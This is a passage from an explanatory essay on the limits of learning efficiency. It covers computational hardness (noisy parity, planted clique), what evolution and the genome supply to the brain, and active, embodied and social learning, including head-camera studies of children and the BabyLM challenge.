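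Elimination uses more data than necessary because it doesn't use the fact that only ten switches are connected. Nobody knows an efficient method that works with close to 80 examples. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) describes this as an open question that Blum posed in 1996.

### Noisy labels

Now suppose the bulb is recorded wrongly 10% of the time. In principle, about 150 examples are still enough to determine the answer. But the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 2e-46, and elimination spreads each error through the equations that follow. No known algorithm solves this noisy version efficiently.

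The best methods are faster than trying every set. The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, from *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000), takes slightly less than exponential time when any number of bits may be connected. For a small hidden set, *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) gives an algorithm whose running time grows as about n^(0.8k), which lowers the exponent by a fifth. *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* (2019) conjectures that no algorithm can make the exponent grow more slowly than k, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no such algorithm is known.

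The conjecture has good support, because cryptographers have built encryption schemes on it and have a strong interest in finding out whether it is false. But it is unproven, and a proof would also resolve the best-known unsolved problem in computer science by showing that P differs from NP. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) advises treating computational bounds critically, partly because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on typical data.

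Statisticians have found similar gaps in many other problems. In the planted clique problem, for example, any two people in a large group of n know each other with probability one half, except that k secretly chosen people all know one another, and the task is to find those k people. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) explains that this is possible in principle once k is above about 2 log2 n, but that known efficient methods need k to be around the square root of n. With a million people, these thresholds are about 40 and 1,000. The survey calls the range between them a "possible-but-hard" regime, where the data contain the answer but no known efficient algorithm can extract it.

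These gaps also occur in smoother problems. In a single-index model, the label depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a curve. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) shows that when only k of the weights are nonzero, the number of examples a statistical query learner needs grows as a power of k, with an exponent set by the shape of the curve.

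### Supplying the intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy to learn if a teacher adds intermediate answers to each example, giving the parity of the first two connected switches, then of the first three, and so on up to all ten. Each of these nine parities depends on only two values the learner can already see, so the learner has to search about half a million pairs nine times, instead of 2.6e23 sets of ten switches once. About 30 examples are enough.

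Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the advantage with pictures of lines that sloped upward or downward. The network received several pictures and had to report the parity of their slopes. When trained only on the final answer, it learned much more slowly as the number of pictures grew, and with enough pictures it made no progress in 20,000 updates. Networks that also received the slope of each line did better after 2,500 updates than the answer-only networks did after 20,000.

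*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved a general version. A simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn the parity of a hidden half of the bits in a polynomial number of updates if its training data include the parities of pairs, then of groups of four, and so on. With enough intermediate steps, the same kind of network can learn any function computable in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently by any algorithm without the steps. The paper also cites an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers, in which written-out calculations raised a language model's accuracy from about 35% to over 99%.

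Kim and Suzuki extended the result to a one-layer transformer. With the correct earlier steps as input, the model learned any parity in a single update. When it had to build on its own earlier outputs, it still learned in a logarithmic number of updates, if extra data helped it filter out unreliable steps. Writing out steps can also help when the model doesn't have to discover which bits matter. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) cites a proof that one pass through a transformer can't recognise the parity of a whole string, then shows that a one-layer transformer can learn to do it step by step.

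The table compares these methods on the problem with 1,000 switches. The figures are rough calculations and leave out constant factors.

| Method | Examples | Operations | Copes with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every set | 80 | 5e24 | Yes, with more examples and computation |
| Gradient descent, final answer only | 80 to many millions, depending on the network | At least 4e23 | Yes |
| Gaussian elimination | 1,000 | 1e9 | No |
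| Search with nine intermediate steps supplied | 30 | 2e7 | Yes, with more examples |

Whoever writes down the steps must already know which switches matter, so the teacher, or whoever first solved the problem, has to do the search instead of the learner. A learner that could choose its own examples would also avoid the search, since flipping one switch at a time reveals the connected ones in about 1,000 trials.

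Reinforcement learning on final answers has a closely related problem, because a chain of reasoning with one wrong step may earn no reward. The test task in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) is a chain of small parities, most of which depend on three earlier bits. A model that guessed every step in a chain of 20 would get them all right about once in a million attempts. Revealing part of the correct reasoning leaves the model fewer steps to guess.

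### Whether natural data contain such problems

Random switches have no structure that could guide a learner, while most things that people want to learn probably do. The staircase is the simplest kind of helpful structure. Suppose the learner sees a score instead of a bulb, and the score is

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + ... + x1x2...x10

where each x is +1 or −1. The last term is the same ten-way parity as before. But the first switch affects the score by itself, so the learner can find it easily. Once it has, the second term depends on only one unknown switch, and so on. Ten searches through 1,000 switches are enough.

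*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) traces how theorists have broadened this idea. In the original staircase functions of 2021, each term with two or more variables adds one variable to a smaller term. In merged staircases, from 2022, a term can build on several earlier terms together. Leap complexity, from 2023, is the largest number of new variables the learner must find at once. The score above has a leap of 1, and the plain ten-switch parity has a leap of 10. Edelman and colleagues cite evidence that the largest leap determines how long a standard network takes to learn. If the number of updates needed for a leap follows the conjectured rule for parities, it grows as n^9 for the parity and only in proportion to n for the staircase.

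Nobody has measured the leaps in human language or in science. Barak and colleagues left open whether tasks such as understanding language or writing programs contain parity-like searches. The closest evidence from natural data in this line of work comes from Edelman and colleagues, who tested networks on 16 tables of real measurements. Such tables often have many irrelevant columns and abrupt patterns, much like the switches. Wide networks did better on small samples, as they had with parities, and starting each neuron with only a few connections sometimes helped. In some cases the networks beat well-tuned random forests, a standard method for tables. The results, which Edelman and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that finding the relevant columns is part of the difficulty, but don't show that the tables contain large leaps.

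The steady fall in language models' loss is consistent with most knowledge building on simpler knowledge. But the loss would fall in much the same way if text also contained patterns that require leaps too large for any current model, because those patterns would only add to the fitted irreducible loss.

### What hardness implies for software headroom

If a problem is as hard as noisy parity, a large increase in effective compute achieves little. Each additional connected switch among 1,000 multiplies the number of possible sets by between 60 and 90. A learner that could just manage 10 switches would need about 1.6e11 times as much computation to manage 16. The 12 orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate would therefore be enough for six more switches, but not for a seventh, which would bring the total increase needed to almost 13 orders of magnitude. If progress beyond human ability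 depends on finding patterns of this kind, the headroom could exist and still bring only modest gains in ability.

For noise-free parity, by contrast, even a proof that gradient descent needs at least 4e23 FLOP wouldn't show that software had reached its limit, because elimination needs 14 orders of magnitude less computation. Proofs about statistical queries can't rule out a similar improvement on more useful problems, but it would have to come from a learner that does something other than average over examples. The examples known so far give less reason to expect such an improvement when the labels are noisy, as they are in most real data.

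Hardness also affects how far the compute needed to train a given ability could fall. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) converts statistical query bounds into bounds on the width of a network. Below a certain width, different targets produce the same gradients, so training can't distinguish between them, even when a much smaller network could represent the answer. Developers therefore can't infer from the small size of a finished model, such as one distilled from a larger model, that they could have trained it from scratch with little compute.

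People learn what they know with the computation a brain performs, helped by evolution and by one another, so none of these results shows that such learning must take more computation than that. Computational hardness could still prevent a machine from learning the same things with far less computation than a brain uses, or from discovering things that nobody has yet broken into steps.

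## What evolution supplied before birth

Evolution had been shaping nervous systems for about 600 million years before humans appeared. If it did most of the learning, childhood is only the last stage, and the usual estimate of 1e24 FLOP for a lifetime of learning greatly understates the computation needed to produce a human mind. If evolution supplied only a good way to learn, 1e24 FLOP is close to all the computation needed by anyone who knows the method. The dispute is about how much newborns inherit, and whether they inherit knowledge or ways of acquiring it.

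### Behaviour that animals don't have to learn

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning algorithms. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one.

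Natural selection can favour innate abilities because an animal that can feed itself and escape predators at birth is more likely to survive its first month than one that has to learn how. Learning is worth the delay when conditions change within a lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

Inheritance and learning often work together. When young rats first explore outside the nest, their brains immediately start forming a map of the space, but the map's contents depend on where they are. Zador suggests that inborn circuits may similarly help children quickly learn the grammar and vocabulary of whichever language they hear.

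Humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, so spiders and colts are a weak guide to how much knowledge people inherit. Evolution also can't have selected for knowledge of programming or calculus, which none of our distant ancestors used. Zador himself points out that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and thinks language and reason may have been fairly easy to add to the brain that mammals already had. So inherited knowledge better explains how a child learns to see and move than how an adult learns a profession.

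### The masked video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tried to measure how much prior knowledge helps people with a new task. They built a game in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and an enemy, pick up a key and reach a door, but they didn't tell players any of this. They then made versions that hid or changed familiar features, and had 120 new people play each one.

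| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Gravity pulls sideways | About 3 |
| Arrow keys work in reverse | About 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Pictures mislead (ice cream for spikes, fire for ladders) | 6.1 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
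| Plain blocks replace the objects, among many decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All the visual clues are missing | 20 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 times in the original. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the payment for finishing from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, since there was also a 30-minute limit.

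The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but the players were all adults, whose knowledge was partly inherited and partly learned. People must learn some of it, such as that keys open doors or that the up arrow makes a character climb. Other parts appear early. Infants expect objects to move as connected wholes by about two months, and group things by similarity at three to five months. They can't quickly recognise particular objects, or tell a safe step from a cliff, until about 18 months. Dubey and colleagues found that the knowledge infants acquire earliest was also the most useful in the game. That fits the idea that this early knowledge is inborn, but a two-month-old has already been awake for more than a million seconds and could have learned a lot in that time.

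Researchers compared people with a machine on a smaller game. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when the researchers disguised the objects. A reinforcement learning system that got extra reward for exploring needed about 4 million in both versions. Disguising the objects therefore cut the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. However, the players could still use everything else they knew, including how gravity works and that games have goals.

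The machine also started with the assumption that things that look the same are the same, so it didn't have to learn this from data. Engineers built the assumption in by designing its network to apply the same filters to every part of the screen. This is probably why the machine needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, missing rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

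### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it holds 2 bits, and the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes, only part of which concerns the brain. *Lost in translation* compares this total to the content of an old compact disc.

| What it describes | Size (bits) |
|---|---|
| All the words a person meets by adulthood, at about 1 bit per character | About 1e9 |
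| The human genome | 6e9 |
| Chinchilla's parameters, at 16 bits each | 1.1e12 |
| A model with 10 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each | 1.6e14 |
| A list of every connection in the human brain | 3.7e15 |

The last figure is Zador's. Picking out one neuron among 1e11 takes 37 bits, and the brain has about 1e14 connections, so a list of them all would be about 600,000 times too long for the genome. The genome of a worm with 302 neurons has room for a complete wiring diagram, but a human genome can only hold rules, such as which types of cell should connect.

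On this view, evolution must have found an architecture, learning rules and reward signals, since it can't have handed down anything like the contents of a trained language model. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone made a case for reward signals in a 2025 interview with Patel. Developers usually train a network on one simple loss, but Marblestone thinks evolution may have built many losses for different areas of the brain. These losses, which he compares to "a lot of Python code", would switch on at different stages of development, producing a curriculum.

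Web Directions' *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* summarises a related theory from Byrnes, in which one part of the brain has inborn responses and prewired circuits, and another part learns to predict those responses. For example, the genome might have to specify only a fear of small things that move quickly over the skin, and a child could then learn to feel the same fear at the sight of a spider or the sound of the word.

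The size of the genome is good evidence that we don't inherit many separate facts, but much weaker evidence that what we do inherit saves little learning. If a tenth of the genome concerned the brain, that would still be 600 million bits, about half as much information as all the words a person meets by adulthood. Genome size is also a poor guide to content, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours.

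A few bits can save a great deal of computation. In the problem with 1,000 switches, a 78-bit message identifying the connected ones would spare a learner the entire search. A brain has limited computation, so a short inheritance could help it far more than the number of bits suggests.

### Compressing networks through a bottleneck

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability fits through such a narrow channel. They used a small network as the genome. Given labels for any two neurons in a larger network, it output the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, and then rebuilt the large network from the small one's output. For handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times.

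| Task | Compression | Performance before any further training | Performance of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| The video game BeamRider | About 3,500 times | Nearly as good as after training | – |
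| Running with a simulated body (HalfCheetah) | 4.9 times | Nearly as good as after training | – |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on the two image tasks, so the small networks passed on a lot of ability. The best compression is still less than a hundredth of the 600,000-fold compression that a human brain would need. However, Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks may compress further.

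Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, found some support for this with memory tasks. Their network takes a string of bits and outputs, for example, the parity of the most recent bits. It handles longer strings by adding copies of a module. With direct training, the number of connections to learn grows in proportion to the length of the string, but when a small network generates the connections, the number of parameters hardly changes. However, one rule can cover every length here because a longer string requires more of the same operation, and human knowledge is much less repetitive.

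In Shuvaev and colleagues' photograph experiment, the compressed networks began with higher scores but didn't learn any faster. Their learning curves matched those of ordinary networks that had already reached the same score. The benefit also depended on the new task. A network with an inheritance from training on handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from nothing. An inheritance from training on photographs was 92 times smaller than the whole trained network, but helped with house numbers as much as copying that network did.

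Inherited wiring can speed up learning in language models. In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter model on 4 billion tokens. They then removed the weakest 20% of its connections and reset the rest to one fixed size, keeping only their signs. They trained the pruned model on the same dataset and repeated the process for six generations, until a quarter of the connections remained. Finally, they trained a new model with this wiring on 100 million different tokens, roughly a child's exposure to language by age ten.

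The model with inherited wiring reached a lower loss than an ordinary model trained on the same 100 million tokens. A model with equally sparse but random wiring did worse than either, so the benefit came from which connections remained. In an exploratory test, a larger model that kept 109 million of its 417 million parameters did about as well after training on 100 million tokens as an ordinary 124-million-parameter model did after training on 4 billion.

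This apparent 40-fold saving in data leaves out the data and computation that produced the wiring. The six earlier generations took about 42,000 updates, compared with 2,000 for the final model. Counting only what a person hears after birth leaves out evolution's contribution in the same way. Specifying the inherited wiring, meaning which quarter of 124 million connections survive and the sign of each, takes up to 130 million bits, or more than one bit for every token in the final training run. The wiring could easily have contained specific knowledge of English as well as a structure that is good for learning.

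### The evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated what it would cost to repeat evolution's search. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. She assumed that the typical ancestor was a tiny animal like a nematode worm, with a nervous system that performs about 1e4 FLOP per second, and that about 1e21 of them were alive at any time. That gives

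1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP per second = 1e41 FLOP

This is 1e17 human lifetimes of computation, or 2e14 times the estimate for Grok 4's training. If a developer had to use that much before the first human-level system could learn, the existence proof from the brain would have little practical value.

The main objection is that this figure measures the computation used to run animals rather than the computation needed to find a good brain. Nearly all of the 1e41 FLOP went into worms moving and feeding. The only feedback selection got from each worm was how many offspring it left, which also depended on disease, digestion and luck. Dividing 1e41 FLOP by the genome's 6e9 bits gives about 2e31 FLOP per bit, while the same calculation for Chinchilla's parameters gives 5e11 FLOP per bit. A bit of genome and a bit of a model's parameters may differ greatly in value, but it would be surprising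 if engineers couldn't improve on such a wasteful search.

Cotra agreed that they could, by using smaller populations and a less noisy measure of success. She left the estimate at 1e41 partly because it might be too low in other ways, such as by leaving out the computation needed to simulate the animals' DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues add that evolution, unlike gradient descent, works without information about which way to change each gene. The search may also have been harder than it looks, because people could only ask the question on a planet where evolution had succeeded, so our history doesn't show how often similar searches fail.

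Cotra also considered a search that needs less compute, based on the genome's size. Under this hypothesis, developers could describe a human-level system with about 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte of the genome, but would have to test each design over years of simulated experience. The search would take about 3e33 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. She doubted that it would work, because nobody knew how to specify such a large brain with so few parameters, or whether gradient descent could find the right ones.

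However much effort the search takes, developers would have to do it only once. Every later training run could start from the same inheritance, just as every child does. So if that estimate of the brain's computation is correct, the human brain still proves that about 1e24 FLOP is enough for a learner with the right start, though not that anyone can find that start with little effort. Researchers can guide their search by studying existing brains, and anyone can download a human genome. But the sequence is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know how cells turn it into a brain.

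### Telling inherited content from inherited learning rules

Inherited content mostly helps with problems like those our ancestors faced, while a better learning rule could help with any subject. The bottleneck experiments can't distinguish the two, because their networks inherit wiring and then learn by ordinary gradient descent. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest optimising the learning rule along with the wiring. An experimenter could then compare networks that inherit the wiring, the learning rule, both or neither, on a familiar subject and on one that no earlier generation had met. Inherited wiring should help mostly with the familiar subject, often before any training. Networks that inherit only the learning rule should start at chance and then learn both subjects faster. Faster learning on the familiar subject alone wouldn't be enough to show that a network had inherited a better learning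 rule, because Kotar and Tuckute's models learned faster with an ordinary one.

Shuffling the inherited connections is a simple further check. When Shuvaev and colleagues did this with the digit network, its initial score fell to chance, but it still learned much faster than usual. The faster learning must have come from the general range of connection strengths, not from any knowledge of digits. Experimenters could also shrink the inheritance step by step. If the advantage survives when only a few thousand bits remain, the network can't be relying on a large store of facts.

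Researchers can control what a newborn animal experiences and give an artificial animal the same experience. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* uses this approach to test which learning algorithms are enough to produce social behaviour. If a general-purpose learner develops the same behaviour from the same experience, the living animal didn't need to inherit that behaviour, though it may have inherited it anyway.

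Nobody can raise children that way, but a practical first step would be to give the masked game to adults who have never played a video game. That would show how much of the original players' advantage came from knowing the conventions of games. It would not separate what those adults inherited from what they learned through years of ordinary seeing and moving.

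## Active, embodied and social learning

Children influence what they experience and when, by looking at what interests them, picking things up and asking questions. The adults around them also name and explain things. A language model in training has no such control, since the next passage of text usually has nothing to do with what the model has already learned. If this difference explains much of human sample efficiency, developers could get the same gain by supplying better data, without finding out how the brain learns from experience.

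### Finding a threshold on a line

Suppose every point on a line from 0 to 1 is labeled 0 below an unknown threshold and 1 above it. A learner has to locate the threshold to one part in a thousand.

If the labelled points fall at random, the learner knows only that the threshold lies between the highest point labelled 0 and the lowest point labelled 1. With n points, that gap is typically about 2/n wide, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 points. A learner that can choose its own points can ask for the label of the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeat. Ten questions narrow the gap to 1/1,024. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to give only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

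Identifying one of 1,000 positions takes about 10 bits of information, and a label carries at most one bit, so no way of choosing questions can reliably find the position with fewer than ten labels. A learner given random points needs many more because most of the points soon fall where it already knows the label. The teacher needs fewer because the positions of the examples carry information as well as their labels.

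A learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help can get even more from the teacher's choices. Suppose the examples are at 0.3, labelled 0, and at 0.5, labelled 1. If they fell there by chance, the threshold could be anywhere in between. If the teacher always puts the two examples at equal distances from the threshold, the threshold must be at 0.4. A child who hears a new word for three different Dalmatians can guess that it means "Dalmatian", because an adult teaching the word "dog" would probably have picked more varied dogs. These inferences fail if the learner is wrong about how the examples were chosen.

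### When questions lose their advantage

Wrong answers make questions much less useful. Castro, Kalish and colleagues, in *Human Active Learning* (2008), give a guarantee for a good questioning strategy when each label is wrong with probability ε. After n questions, its expected error is at most

2 × (1/2 + √(ε(1−ε)))^(n/2)

They also give a minimum for any learner that relies on random points:

(1/4) × ((1+2ε)/(1−2ε))^(2ε) / (n+1)

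If 40% of the labels are wrong, the strategy may need about 1,500 questions to reach an error of one thousandth, while the minimum for random points is about 1,450. The figure of 1,500 is a cautious guarantee, and a better strategy might need fewer questions. But with so many wrong labels, each answer carries only about 0.03 bits, so even a perfect strategy would need roughly 340. Most of the original hundredfold advantage is lost, at least at this precision. The most informative questions can also be the hardest to answer, because they concern cases close to the boundary.

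Rare targets cause a different problem. Suppose the label is 1 only on one short stretch that covers a thousandth of the line. Nearly every question gets the answer 0 and rules out only a small neighbourhood, so the learner may need hundreds of questions to find the stretch, whereas a teacher can reveal it with one example.

Good questions also can't reduce the amount of information a learner needs. If a date of birth takes 15 bits to specify, nobody can reliably find it with fewer than 15 yes-or-no questions. Active learning is therefore most useful when a few well-chosen observations can reveal a general rule, and much less useful for learning the many separate facts in human writing.

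### People on the same task

Castro and colleagues gave the threshold problem to 33 university students. A computer showed them shapes that varied gradually from spiky to smooth, described as alien eggs. Spiky eggs usually hatched snakes and smooth eggs usually hatched birds, and the students had to find the shape at which the usual result changed from snake to bird. Fourteen students chose which eggs to hatch, 13 received random eggs, and six received eggs chosen by a good questioning algorithm. Each session had 45 eggs, and the share of misleading results varied from none to 40%.

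When there was little noise, students who chose their own eggs clearly did better than those given random eggs. At 40% noise, the two groups did about equally well.

| Misleading results | Questions in which students halved their error | Questions in which the guarantee halves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 |
| 5% | 17 | 4 |
| 10% | 19 | 6 |
| 20% | 23 | 13 |
| 40% | About 140 | About 140 |

With perfect labels, each halving takes only one question. Part of the students' slowness came from their eyesight. They could barely distinguish shapes 0.06 apart on the scale, a gap that perfect halving would reach after four questions. The students with random eggs also learned more slowly than the best rate possible in theory, and they showed no clear improvement at noise levels of 10% and 20%. On this artificial task, the students learned inefficiently whether or not they chose their own data.

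The students who received eggs from the algorithm did best when the noise was high. Nearly all of them had noticed that its choices closed in on the boundary, so they placed their guesses near the latest egg, which worked. Castro and colleagues doubt that this counts as learning the boundary, but it is the kind of inference from a teacher's choices that the theory predicts.

Other experiments have given mixed results on how well people choose questions. Nelson and Movellan asked people to discover a hidden concept by testing numbers. The participants largely agreed about which numbers to test, but an ideal information-gatherer would generally have chosen differently. In a later exploratory study, Nelson, Tenenbaum and Movellan found that people's choices might be explained well by a search for information.

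### Learning from a child's camera

Head-mounted cameras let researchers give a machine some of a child's experience. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video recorded from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings contained 37,500 utterances and covered about 1% of the child's waking life. The researchers trained two networks, one for images and one for transcribed speech, to give similar outputs for a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different outputs for frames and words from different moments.

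They then gave the model a word and four frames, one of which showed the right object. Across 22 common words, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the utterances before training, the score fell to 26.7%, so the model had learned from words and objects occurring together. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7% on the same test.

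However, the test frames came from the same child's surroundings. On pictures of 64 kinds of isolated object, the child-trained model scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that current models can make meaningful generalisations from less input than they get. The first test supports this for common words in familiar rooms, but the second shows how much the extra data can help.

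More hours of recording haven't solved the problem. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on 863 hours from BabyView, a larger collection of children's recordings. They tested the models on simple grammar and on words of many different frequencies, with two choices per trial. The best BabyView model averaged 53.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The same model design scored 56.1% after training on instructional videos and 66.5% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs.

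Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely speech in the home describes what the camera shows. When they mismatched all the photographs and captions, the score fell to 48.8%. With three quarters mismatched, it was still 61.2%, higher than with instructional videos. So either useful pairings are extremely rare in the children's recordings, or something else about them also makes learning difficult. The utterances average only five words, and automatic transcription makes mistakes. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) reports a word error rate of 35% for one transcription system on BabyView.

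Physical understanding seems much easier to learn from such recordings. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of waking experience. The network received one video frame and a tenth of another taken less than half a second later, and had to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame showed what everything looked like, so the visible patches of the later frame were mostly useful for working out what had moved.

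The researchers extracted answers from the trained model by slightly changing its input. To find the edges of an object, for example, they moved one small patch of it and checked which other parts of the picture moved with it in the model's prediction. The model judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, and came close to 100% on most tests of how objects move when a hand pushes or lifts them. A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from one child performed similarly on most tasks, even when it was trained on them only once, in order of the child's age.

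| Study | Recordings | Test | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues | 61 hours, one child | Match a word to a familiar scene | 61.6% | 25% |
| Vong and colleagues | 61 hours, one child | Match a word to an isolated object | 34.7% | 25% |
| Lin and colleagues | 863 hours | Words and grammar matched to pictures | 53.6% | 50% |
| Aw and colleagues | 868 hours | Which of two points is farther away | Over 90% | 50% |

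The learning rule mattered in Aw and colleagues' experiment. When they hid equal shares of both frames, the model did substantially worse with the same recordings. The method for extracting answers, which the researchers designed by hand, also mattered. They suggest that evolution may have built corresponding circuits into the brain, in which case children would inherit that part rather than learn it. Their model also doesn't learn words, so it doesn't explain how children manage the task that Lin and colleagues' models failed.

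### The value of choosing where to look

A recording already contains some of the child's choices, because the camera points where the child turns. In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) measured what eye movements add. They recorded 38 toddlers and their caregivers playing with 24 toys for about 15 minutes. The researchers cropped the video to the small area around each toddler's point of gaze and trained a network to give similar outputs for views close together in time. They then tested how well a simple classifier could recognise the toys from the network's output.

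| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small area around the toddler's gaze | 86.3% |
| Small area at the centre of the camera's view | 83.8% |
| Wide view without eye tracking | 78.4% |
| Small area at a random point | 73.6% |

The toddlers' eye movements reduced errors by about 15% compared with always using the centre of the view, and by nearly half compared with looking at random. The toddlers tended to look at toys in their hands for longer than the adults did, which probably gave the network more views of the same object from different sides. These gains are useful, but they come from one room and 24 toys and don't suggest that learning could become several orders of magnitude more efficient.

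A child's recorded choices may also be less useful to a model than choices the model makes itself. A child who already knows what a cup is may ignore it and examine a spoon, while a model trained on the recording may still need to learn about cups. A fairer test would let the model control its own camera and hands, so that it could examine what it hasn't yet learned about. The failure of models trained on BabyView is therefore evidence against current learning methods, but it doesn't show how much a child gains from acting.

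### Blind and deafblind learners

People who lack a sense help test how much sensory data learning requires. Byrnes and Patel cite people blind from birth, who receive none of the 2.4e15 bits of visual data that a sighted child receives by age 12, according to the LessWrong essay. Deaf children with signing parents learn to sign at about the age when hearing children learn to talk.

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. When she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan began spelling words into her hand, and in 1904 she graduated from Radcliffe College. Even if someone had spelled five letters a second into her hand for every waking hour from birth to 18, she would have received only about 2 billion letters. At roughly one bit per letter, that is about a millionth of the figure for sight.

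Helen Keller's case shows that advanced learning doesn't require a childhood of seeing and hearing. However, she had 19 months of sight and hearing and later years of intensive private teaching, and one famous case can't show what deafblind people usually achieve. Her case also doesn't show that a body is unnecessary, because she could still handle objects, move around and notice the results.

Access to language seems to matter more than the amount of sensory data. Deaf children who can't follow the speech around them and aren't exposed to a sign language until late childhood often have lasting difficulty with grammar, even though they can see well. This fits the idea that other people supply a small amount of especially useful data better than the idea that learning depends mainly on the number of bits that reach the brain.

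### Speech to children and teaching

Many adults speak to small children in short, slow, repetitive sentences, with exaggerated changes of pitch. They often talk about whatever the child is looking at. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes 478 hours of recordings from three infants, in which most utterances are simple instructions and descriptions from caregivers.

Clear labels help machines learn. Vong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled frames and found that one direct label was worth at least seven examples from ordinary speech. Simple speech is less certain to help machines learn grammar. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study in which training on speech to children didn't consistently improve the models' grammar in English, French or German.

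Children can also learn to talk with very little speech addressed to them. In some Maya villages in Mexico, and among the Tsimane people of Bolivia, adults speak directly to young children for only a few minutes an hour or less. The children hear plenty of conversation between other people, so they still have data to learn from, and in at least one Maya village they reach early language milestones at about the usual ages. Elsewhere, children who are spoken to more tend to have larger vocabularies, so direct speech probably helps.

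Teaching matters more in subjects that nobody picks up by listening. A student can learn calculus in a year because earlier mathematicians found the ideas and teachers arranged them in steps. As with the hidden parity, a teacher who supplies intermediate results spares the student most of the search. Some of a modern adult's apparent sample efficiency therefore comes from centuries of other people's work, which isn't included in a count of words heard since birth.

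### The BabyLM challenge

If people learn language efficiently because they get simpler or more interactive data, models trained in similar ways should improve. Researchers have tested this since 2023 in the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Vong and colleagues cite estimates that young children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so 10 million words is about 17 months to 5 years of listening.

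Entrants may choose their own text or use the organisers' collection. In the 2026 version, 28.4 million of the 100 million words are speech to children. Most of the rest comes from film subtitles, children's stories, a simplified edition of Wikipedia and conversations between adults.

The early BabyLM rounds allowed unlimited passes over the text, and the organisers concluded in 2024 that more compute was associated with better results. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that entries have been limited to about ten passes since 2025, partly because children don't hear each sentence hundreds of times. The organisers don't limit FLOP and doubt that entries use more computation than a child's brain. A rough calculation supports them. A model with 100 million parameters that makes ten passes over 100 million words uses about 6e17 FLOP, less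 than a millionth of the central estimate for a human lifetime.

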